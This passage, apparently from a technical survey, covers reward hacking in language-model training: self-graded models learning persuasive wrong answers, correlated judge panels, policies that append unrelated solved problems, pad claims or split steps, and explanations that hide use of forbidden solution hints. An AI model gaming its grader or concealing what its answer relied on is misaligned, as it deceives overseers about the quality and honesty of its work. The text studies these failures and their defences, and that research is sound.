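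For long gibberish, the objection is a strong one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for text that scored high with an older 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best they found was up to 133 tokens long, and its log-probability under the starting policy was about −1,340. If a policy gave that text 1% of the time and behaved as before otherwise, its KL divergence would be

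0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.4

The policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With a penalty strength of β = 0.01, the policy would lose 0.13 to the penalty, so training should discourage the text. The gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.002.

That value is low, but Hahm and colleagues used 0.001 in their experiments on biased preference data. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish also had a much bigger lead, at 26 points over GPT-5's answers. If its tokens were as improbable as those in the older example, at about 10 units of KL each, a policy that always gave one 2,048-token text would incur a penalty of roughly 200 points at β = 0.01, far more than that lead. At β = 0.001 the penalty would be about 20 points, and the gibberish would come out ahead. Repetition could reduce the penalty further, because repeated fragments are easier for a language model to predict.

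Short empty answers, by contrast, incur only a small KL penalty because they have so few tokens. Suppose the starting policy gives an opener as its whole answer once in a million tries. Giving it every time produces a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.14. If the judge awards one point for each accepted answer and accepts 90% of the openers, while honest attempts earn half a point on average, switching to the opener raises the average reward by 0.4, which exceeds the penalty.

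Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run supports this, since it collapsed despite a KL penalty with a starting strength of 0.01. Their software also rescaled the rewards, so the calculations above are only a rough guide to that run. A stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse, but it would also have held back useful learning.

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not very rare. Suppose a score of t or more has probability 1/t² under the starting policy. A new policy can produce such scores with probability 1/t, which adds about 1 to its average reward however large t is. But the KL divergence shrinks as t grows, from about 0.007 at t = 1,000 to about 0.00001 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain this reward with almost no penalty and without becoming any more useful.

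If the probability instead falls like exp(−t), the divergence stays close to 1 and the trick doesn't work. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit in their model. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores of two reward models looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Both reward models are old and small, so this result may not hold for current ones. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality, as the proof assumes.

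Tamber and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02, and the more robust reward models still led to better policies at both strengths. The penalty therefore did not remove the need for a better reward model in these runs. A KL penalty protects least against fluent errors that persuade by their meaning, such as a plausible explanation of a wrong answer, because a policy may already write those often.

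## Answers and explanations a model writes to convince its own grader

A wrong solution to a maths problem, set out in clear steps, can persuade a judge without any fake source or odd string of text. People accept such answers too, as raters did in Wen and colleagues' study. The risk is greatest when a model learns from its own grading, or from that of a similar model. Developers like this kind of training because it needs neither human raters nor an answer key, but without a key they may not notice when the grades no longer reflect whether answers are correct.

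### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far an answer's ability to convince a grader can diverge from its correctness. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The same model then judged each answer, given the question, the working and the final answer but no reference answer. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected for the same question. The experiment ran this cycle twice and was repeated with three random seeds.

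For the audit, Zhou compared the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions with the answer key, which was never given to the judge or used in training.

Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers, although only 20.9% were right. After training, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were right. The judge was much too lenient from the start, and training raised its acceptance rate by another 22 points without making the answers more accurate.

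Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by having it reply in a short fixed format and switching off its longer reasoning. With reasoning on, the same model answered 84% of a similar set of questions correctly. The main result therefore describes a policy working well below its ability, used as a stand-in for one facing problems at the limit of its ability.

Because one model both wrote and graded the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. To check, Zhou had the untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after training, using 128 of the test questions. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had changed. The wrong answers that got through after training were neatly set out and somewhat shorter than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic, unlike the empty phrases that fooled judges in the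 previous section.

Training on the answer key with the same algorithm and questions raised accuracy by 3 points and did not widen the gap between acceptance and accuracy. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, rather than DPO, caused the gap to widen.

However, the effect does not always occur. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. The effect was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which judged its own answers strictly to begin with.

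### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false positive rate, and FNR its false negative rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts the right answers it doesn't reject, plus the wrong answers it fails to catch:

acceptance rate = a · (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

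gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

In one of the three runs, accuracy after training was about 0.20, the false positive rate was 0.906 and the false negative rate was 0.035. Then

gap = 0.80 · 0.906 − 0.20 · 0.035 = 0.725 − 0.007 = 0.718

The judge overstated accuracy by about 72 points in that run, and by 73.5 on average across the three runs. Its mistakes on right answers hardly affected the gap, because there were few right answers and it rejected few of them.

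The gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is 0.80 in this example, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. No experiment could break this bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The bound is still useful for seeing where a large gap is possible, and in the experiment a policy came close to it.

When accuracy is high, the judge cannot overstate it by much. With reasoning on and accuracy at 84%, the gap between the judge's estimate and actual accuracy was 8.6 points after training. On TruthfulQA, where the policy was 89% accurate, the judge slightly understated accuracy.

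The judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In the run with reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, and the gap stayed small only because there were so few wrong answers. A policy that does well overall may still get most of the hardest questions wrong, and on those questions training can reward convincing errors as before.

### Why a panel shares the weakness

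One defence is to require judges from different developers to all accept an answer. Zhou had several other models grade the policy's answers from before and after training. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
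| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. It accepted about 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Averaged over the three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

Extra judges help so little because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5% of wrong answers (0.5³). Instead, all three accept 72.9% of the plausible ones (0.9³) and 0.1% of the rest (0.1³), or 36.5% overall. If training teaches the policy to make all its wrong answers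 plausible, all three judges will accept 72.9% of them, and a majority vote will accept 97.2%.

Zhou proved a general version of this. The proof assumes that every judge's verdict on a wrong answer depends on one shared signal, how plausible the answer looks, that no judge becomes less likely to accept as this signal rises, and that the judges err independently once it is fixed. Under these assumptions, the chance that all the judges accept a wrong answer is at least the product of their separate false positive rates. Under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, the panel becomes more lenient, or at least no stricter, as wrong answers become more plausible.

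The proof depends on the assumption that the judges share one signal. A judge that redid the calculation would not fit that assumption, and adding it could make the panel far stricter. The proof doesn't establish that real judges share a signal, but the overlap in their mistakes is evidence that they do. Their acceptances of wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, and all three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they were independent.

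Using the panel as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once without changing accuracy. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73% on the smaller test set. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%.

Judges also share many errors on ordinary answers that no policy has optimised. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent judges:

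effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to about 3 / (1 + 2 · 0.56), or 1.4, independent judges. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

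Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others.

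Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures independent information and does not predict a majority vote's accuracy. In their test, the majority of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, slightly better than the average judge.

Adding a model that argues against an answer may help a judge more than adding another voter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind that rewarded a policy for solving maths problems according to a judge's verdicts. In every set-up the team tried, the policy learned to fool the judge, and accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. The team then had a second model attack each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off there, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training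 on true answers.

The critic also used manipulative tactics on the judge. Its critiques pointed out real mistakes, but they used capital letters and called flaws catastrophic. In early tests with no length limit on its visible critiques, accuracy collapsed.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to check more carefully helped only a little in Zhou's study. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted an acceptance only when the two answers matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the judge's prompt. This test had fewer than 100 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single mistake.

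Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which an answer already in the prompt biases the judge towards it. A judge that works out its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should have been at most about 7%. When it was only told to recompute, the rate was 71.9%, so it can't have been working independently.

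Anchoring may not fully explain the improvement, because the repair also replaced the judge's opinion with a test for matching answers. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems could reason for up to 2,048, so some of the improvement there could come from the longer reasoning.

Hiding the policy's answer worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The repair stopped the judge from overstating the policy's accuracy but barely changed the accuracy itself.

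In effect, the repair has the judge produce the missing reference answer, so it fails when the judge can't solve the task. Zhou showed this without any training, using 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose among them, and hidden tests measured how often the chosen program worked. The table shows the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the real pass rate for the chosen programs.

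| Judge | Gap with ordinary judging | Gap when the judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

Most of the smallest judge's own solutions were wrong, so comparing programs with them did more harm than good. A judge with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion.

The main experiment was unusually favourable to the repair. The policy got only 20% of the problems right because it couldn't reason at length, while the same model could solve 93% as the judge, when it was able to do so. If a policy fails because the problems are hard, a similar model will probably fail on them too, so the gap can be large where the repair is weakest. The method also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice. Like any reference answer, the judge's own answer can't show whether a cited article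 exists.

A judge that reasons before scoring can still reward fabricated justifications. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against them. Policies trained against judges that scored immediately eventually got lower scores from the larger judge, which exposed the problem. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first scored very well with the larger judge too, by writing fabricated justifications and favourable assessments of their own output. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred such a policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. Using a stronger judge gave no protection here, and it was a poor check on the policies because the same outputs fooled it.

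### Full marks for solving a different problem

A judge can also reward material that is true but irrelevant. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judges to grade maths solutions, using labels from another model's repeated verdicts instead of an answer key. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against these judges. The policy learned to attempt the set problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judges gave it full marks for solving the appended problem.

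In the published example, the question asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The policy correctly worked out a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour but gave that as its final answer instead of 204 minutes, the right answer. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received a reward of 1.0.

With judges that checked answers step by step, the average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With a judge that gave only a final verdict, this took until about step 400. In every case, accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The judges could have detected the switch because their input included the original question. Similarly, the reward models in Shen and colleagues' tests had the relevant facts but did not use them.

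A simple program fixed this by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer, in the right place, with nothing after it. With that rule, a policy trained on the best judge's verdicts averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on true answers. Some of the tests are small, so the lead may not mean much, but training on a judge's verdicts clearly can work once a program blocks the easiest way to cheat.

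The policy learned other ways to raise its reward when Rahman and colleagues changed how the reward was calculated. When part of the reward depended on the share of steps marked correct, the policy broke simple arithmetic into trivial steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later. When the reward instead divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

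### Late collapse, and what a few true answers prevent

Training on a model's own verdicts can work well for a long time before it fails. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and used the same model as the judge. The reward was the log probability that the judge would answer yes when asked whether the solution was correct. This policy could write out its reasoning, unlike Zhou's. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as high as with training on true answers.

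Rentschler and Roberts then continued training far past that point. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. In one late example, a customer has chosen food worth $15 and needs to spend $18 to get free delivery. The policy gave the answer 12 before calculating anything, miscalculated the food total as $18, and finished with "18 − 18 + 12 = 12". Other late answers repeated the final number many times or described it as the only logical conclusion.

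Averaging the verdicts of four judges from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. However, accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the questions, and it declined only slightly when they did so for 1%.

One proposed explanation is that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of what counts as correct. The reward formula may offer a simpler one, because it takes the logarithm of the judge's probability that a solution is correct, and that logarithm falls steeply as the probability nears zero. Suppose that, without the true answer, the judge gives a convincing wrong solution a 99% chance of being correct and an honest right one 90%. The wrong solution scores about 0.1 higher. If the judge has the true answer in its prompt and gives the wrong solution 0.1% and the right one 99%, the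 right solution scores about 6.9 higher.

If 10% of questions come with the true answer, they contribute an average of 0.69 in favour of right solutions, against 0.09 in favour of wrong ones. At 1%, the figures nearly balance, at 0.07 and 0.09, which would fit the slight decline. The policy also can't distinguish the questions that have a true answer attached, so it can't limit its convincing errors to the others. Rentschler and Roberts did not test either explanation.

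Stopping early would avoid the collapse too, but developers need some true answers to know when accuracy has peaked.

Rewarding agreement instead of a judge's approval leads to a similar collapse. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each answer for matching the most common of 16 answers to the same problem. For around 150 steps, this worked about as well as training on true answers. The policy then began giving identical wrong answers, which earn the maximum reward. Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to weights shared across problems. Training that makes the model more certain on one problem also shifts its answers to others. In Ding's experiments with a small network, removing the shared part of the change prevented the collapse.

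*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that adding true labels to well-chosen questions also substantially reduces the collapse, although its method for choosing the questions had access to the true answers.

### Explanations that hide what the answer relied on

Checking the final answer doesn't reveal whether the explanation beside it is honest. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied explanations that leave out what the policy relied on. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes.

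The scorers were two scalar reward models from the Skywork family. To see what they reward, Ferreira and colleagues had a larger model write three answers to each of 200 maths problems and scored them with the 27-billion-parameter reward model. Right answers tended to score higher when they did not mention the book's solutions than when they disclosed using them. When the prompt had no instruction about the book, both kinds of answer scored well.

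Penalising an admitted violation is reasonable, but the reward model can't penalise a violation that the answer doesn't mention. The policy therefore gets the highest reward by using the solution without mentioning it.

Best-of-16 selection with this reward model raised accuracy on the maths problems from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers in which the model admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0, so much of the gain came from picking better answers in general. These figures therefore don't show that selection increased copying, but the number of answers that seemed to depend on the book without mentioning it did grow.

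Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model evidence of what had really caused the policy's answer. They ran each prompt again with the solution replaced by one to an unrelated problem, or with the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person". If the policy's answer changed, their software added a sentence to the original response admitting that the policy had used the forbidden information. The policy could not leave this sentence out, and the reward model stayed the same.

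One rule added the sentence whenever the answer changed, and the other added it only when the original answer was right or stereotypical and the new one wasn't. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after DPO training with the larger reward model. An explanation counted as unfaithful if it didn't acknowledge the clue and the answer was right or stereotypical only when the clue was present.

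| Training | Maths problems | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Confession added after any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Confession added only after a suspicious change | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Across both reward models and two ways of sampling answers, the added sentence reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. The effect was much stronger on pronouns, and both exceptions were on maths problems under the rule that reacted to any change. A model can answer a hard problem differently the second time for many reasons, so a changed answer is weak evidence that it had copied the first one. The stricter rule filters out some of these false alarms, but on maths problems it needs the right answer.

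With the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations became slightly less common on the pronoun task after ordinary preference training, even without the added sentence.

The method also requires knowing which clue the policy might be using and being able to write the same prompt without it. Ferreira and colleagues inserted the clues themselves, but a developer working with an ordinary prompt would first have to find them.

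## Rewards that check cited sources and factual claims

Even a judge that works out its own answer has to look up a cited article to find out whether it exists. Several teams have trained language models on rewards that depend on looking things up, which made false claims much less common. The effect on fabricated references depends on what the scorer looks up.

Suppose an answer recommends a drug and cites a clinical trial. A full check would establish whether the trial exists, whether its results support the recommendation, and whether it is reliable. A citation can pass one check and fail the next. The trial may exist but have tested a different drug, or it may support the recommendation but have been badly run.

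### Handing raters the source

Early systems left the checking to people and tried to make it easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages from the pages it opened, and write an answer that cited them. The software accepted a passage only if it appeared on the open page, so the model couldn't invent one.

Paid labelers then compared pairs of answers, each shown with its passages. They judged accuracy from the passages instead of doing their own research, and were instructed to focus on relevance, coherence and trustworthy references. The reward model received the same passages, but it learned only from the labelers' overall verdicts on about 16,000 comparisons, with no separate label for whether a source was trustworthy.

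Nakano and colleagues warned that rewarding a model for citing passages that labelers find convincing encourages cherry-picking, because the passages may misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and in one case it told the user that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which gives a word-for-word quotation and the source document's title with each answer. Raters decided whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also picked the better of two answers.

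The reward model also received only the quotation, so that it had the same information as the raters. Neither could detect when the document's next sentence reversed the quotation's meaning. The policies in Wen and colleagues' study exploited a similar weakness by quoting real fragments that favoured the wrong choice.

Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward model scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%. But it did no better than before on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A document can support a false answer if it repeats a myth or describes a fictional world, and Menick and colleagues did not screen out untrustworthy sources.

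### Scoring an answer claim by claim

People are too slow to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so newer methods automate the check:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. A program searches for documents about each claim.
3. A language model reads the documents and decides whether they support the claim.
4. A formula turns the results into a reward.

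The simplest formula is the share of claims that the documents support. It has an obvious weakness, because a policy can raise that share by making only safe claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, proposed a reward with two more terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which should reward relevance. The weights λ and μ set how much these two terms count. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and limits the score of very short answers, since a single true claim earns only 0.5 from the first term.

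Suppose a user asks for a biography of a scientist. The table compares four possible answers, leaving out the relevance term. The last column shows a reward that equals 1 only if every claim passes.

| Answer | Supported claims | Share supported | First two terms, λ = 0.1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.01 | 1 |
| Detailed, with four errors | 16 of 20 | 80% | 1.05 | 0 |
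| The same, plus 20 obvious truths | 36 of 40 | 90% | 1.24 | 0 |
| Detailed, with the errors removed | 16 of 16 | 100% | 1.22 | 1 |

When the reward is the share alone, the short answer scores higher than the detailed one and the same as the corrected one. The detail term puts the detailed answer slightly ahead of the short one, but it also means that padding the answer raises the reward more than correcting it does. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding, but it gives none for detail either.

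Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of their reward. The table shows results averaged over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
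| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The team had warned that rewarding only the share of supported claims makes answers less detailed, as several earlier studies found. In this experiment the number of supported claims rose instead, but the answers became less relevant. Adding the detail term made this worse, because the policy added general statements that were true but irrelevant. When asked about a particular immigration lawyer, one early model wrote a sentence about him and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

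The paper's main model has λ set to zero, so its reward consists of relevance and the share of claims that are supported. Its answers still contained 23% more supported claims than the original model's, but about a third of its claims remained unsupported.

The team produced these figures with the same general method that supplied the reward, but ran it with different language models. A policy that had learned to exploit gaps in the method could therefore score well in both training and testing. The team did not have people check the answers because of the cost.

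The method also searches for its own documents instead of checking the answer's references, so a true claim can earn full credit even if the answer attributes it to an article that doesn't exist.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) applies a similar check to the policy's reasoning. A language model judges whether the evidence supports each sentence, and the method adds the average result to the reward for a correct final answer. A policy could in principle raise that average by adding trivially true sentences, much as Rahman and colleagues' policy split arithmetic into trivial steps.

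### One error and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested an all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their scorer retrieves passages related to the whole answer, and a judge checks whether they contradict the answer. The reward is 0 if the judge finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Not having to split the answer into claims made training two to four times faster.

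The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of figures are error rates, each averaged over two tests. AlpacaEval is an automated test of general answer quality, and higher scores are better.

| Source of the reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
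| Claim-by-claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on a general judge's scores made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

The all-or-nothing reward removed many errors without removing much correct information. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time, but the share of questions it got right fell only from about 20% to 18%.

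The comparison with the claim-by-claim score is probably too favourable to the all-or-nothing reward, because the claim-by-claim score seems to have lacked a relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that answers got worse without one.

An all-or-nothing reward can also encourage short answers, because each extra claim adds another chance to fail. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. The KL penalty, weighted by β, has to counteract this. In one test with β = 0.001, the policy learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented it. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model also used 0.001, but the team had a rule to stop training if results on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

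The bigger problem for fabricated references is that the judge checks for contradictions, not support. Web pages are unlikely to mention an article that doesn't exist, let alone contradict the reference to it. An invented reference would therefore usually pass, as would any false claim too obscure for the retrieved pages to cover.

### Adding factual checks to a preference score

Factual accuracy is only part of what people want from an answer, so some developers add a factual check to an ordinary reward model. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, use the sum

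r = λ · (preference score) + w₁ · (factual check) + w₂ · (instruction check)

with all the weights set to 1. A language model first decides which checks a prompt needs. For the factual check, it compares two answers, lists the facts on which they differ, gathers evidence about those facts, and scores each answer. Checking only the differences saves a lot of searching.

By default, the evidence comes from the language model's own memory, so the check is more like a careful judge than a verifier. It can't establish whether an unfamiliar article exists.

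In tests by Peng and colleagues, checking facts from a model's memory often worked better than searching for them. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, the preference score alone picked the better answer 51.9% of the time. Adding checks by GPT-4o mini raised this to 68.2% when the model relied on memory and 60.7% when it used a search engine. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results made the checks less accurate. With the weaker Llama 3 8B, searching helped on this benchmark but hurt on RM-Bench.

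They also used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Before this training, the model got 54.8% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Training on pairs chosen by the preference score alone lowered this to 51.6%, while using the combined score raised it to 55.3%. Most of the combined score's advantage on this test therefore came from avoiding the drop.

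Adding the factual and preference scores lets an answer that fails the factual check win if its preference score is high enough. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a factual checklist with a preference reward model, and adds a format reward and a length penalty.

### Rewarding the citation itself

None of these automated rewards tests whether the answer's own references are real. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a course project at Stanford, built a reward that does. A program searches two scholarly databases for each reference and accepts it if the title, authors, journal and year match a record closely enough. The reward is

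R = (real − 2 · fake) / total − 0.1 · (share of sentences without a citation)

and an answer with no references gets −1.

Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of fake references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training, then rose to 79.7% by the end. The number of real references in the test answers rose from 168 to 287. The improvement was modest, and a 70-billion-parameter model without this training did better, with 68.5% fake references.

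Under this formula, the policy would have earned more by citing nothing. If a share f of its references is fake, the main term equals 1 − 3f, which is below −1 whenever f is more than two-thirds. At its best, the policy averaged −1.31, while an answer without references would have earned −1. Goyal included the −1 penalty to discourage leaving out references, but it was too small for a model that fabricated so often. The policy may have kept citing because it rarely produced an answer without any references, which would have left training few such answers to reinforce.

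The policy learned to cite famous papers, which it was more likely to remember correctly. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it cited well-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which earned reward but didn't help the reader.

Goyal calls the reward signal "unspoofable" because a reference either matches a database record or doesn't. The program accepted no fakes in a test on 47 references, but at most 12 of those were fake. Naboulsi checked citations by hand and found fakes among those that a similar database search had confirmed.

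A reward for research agents also has to check what the source contains. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents to answer questions that require several linked searches. Suppose the question asks for a novelist who was born in a port city and taught at a university founded by a shipowner. Before training, a language model breaks the question into single facts. A judge then gives credit for a fact only if:

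- the agent's final response names the people, places or organisations involved;
- the cited pages support the fact;
- a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer.

The last condition keeps agents from being rewarded for well-sourced but unrelated facts. For example, an agent could cite a good source showing that a shipowner founded some university, even if the novelist never taught there. Without this condition, agents learned to collect such facts, and accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants, fell from 50.2% to 44.0%.

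The training software takes the text of cited pages from the record of what the agent found while browsing, so an invented web address has no text and can't support any claim. The software reads at most 20 cited addresses, to stop agents from citing everything they find.

A right answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for supported facts, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Giving wrong answers credit for their citations lowered the GAIA score to 40.8%, below its level before reinforcement learning. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead uses a weighted sum. Citation quality has a weight of 0.2, the same as correct formatting, so a report with poor citations can still earn most of the reward.

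Compared with rewarding right answers alone, the citation reward raised accuracy by an average of 8.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter agent and 6.0 points for a 30-billion-parameter one, when both had room for long searches. The larger agent also gave more evidence for its answers. On questions that every version of it solved, each containing about ten facts, it supported and connected 4.5 facts before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on right answers alone, and 5.2 after training with the citation reward.

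The judge agreed with people on 95% of 164 facts, but these came from ten runs by an agent that had not been trained against the judge. Agreement could be lower once an agent has learned what the judge accepts. The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so an agent can attach the wrong citation to a claim without penalty if another cited page supports the claim.

### Penalties for unsupported evidence

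A policy will offer doubtful evidence if there is no penalty when the scorer rejects it. Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) add such a penalty in *Defake-o3*. Their model decides whether an image is AI-generated and, if so, draws boxes around the flaws and describes them.

To score these descriptions, the team trained a reward model, the Evidence Verifier, on human labels. Three people judged each piece of evidence, checking that the description matched the contents of the box and that the flaw was specific to AI-generated images. "Smooth skin" would fail the second check, because retouched photographs have it too.

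The reward model gives each piece of evidence a score s between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 costs the policy 1 point. Anything else earns (s − 0.5) / 0.5, but only the best item counts in full, the second best counts half, and the rest count for nothing. Suppose the policy reports three flaws with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It earns

0.8 + 0.5 · 0.6 − 1 = 0.1

The policy would have earned 1.1 if it had left out the doubtful third flaw. Once it has two good items, adding weak evidence can only lower the reward.

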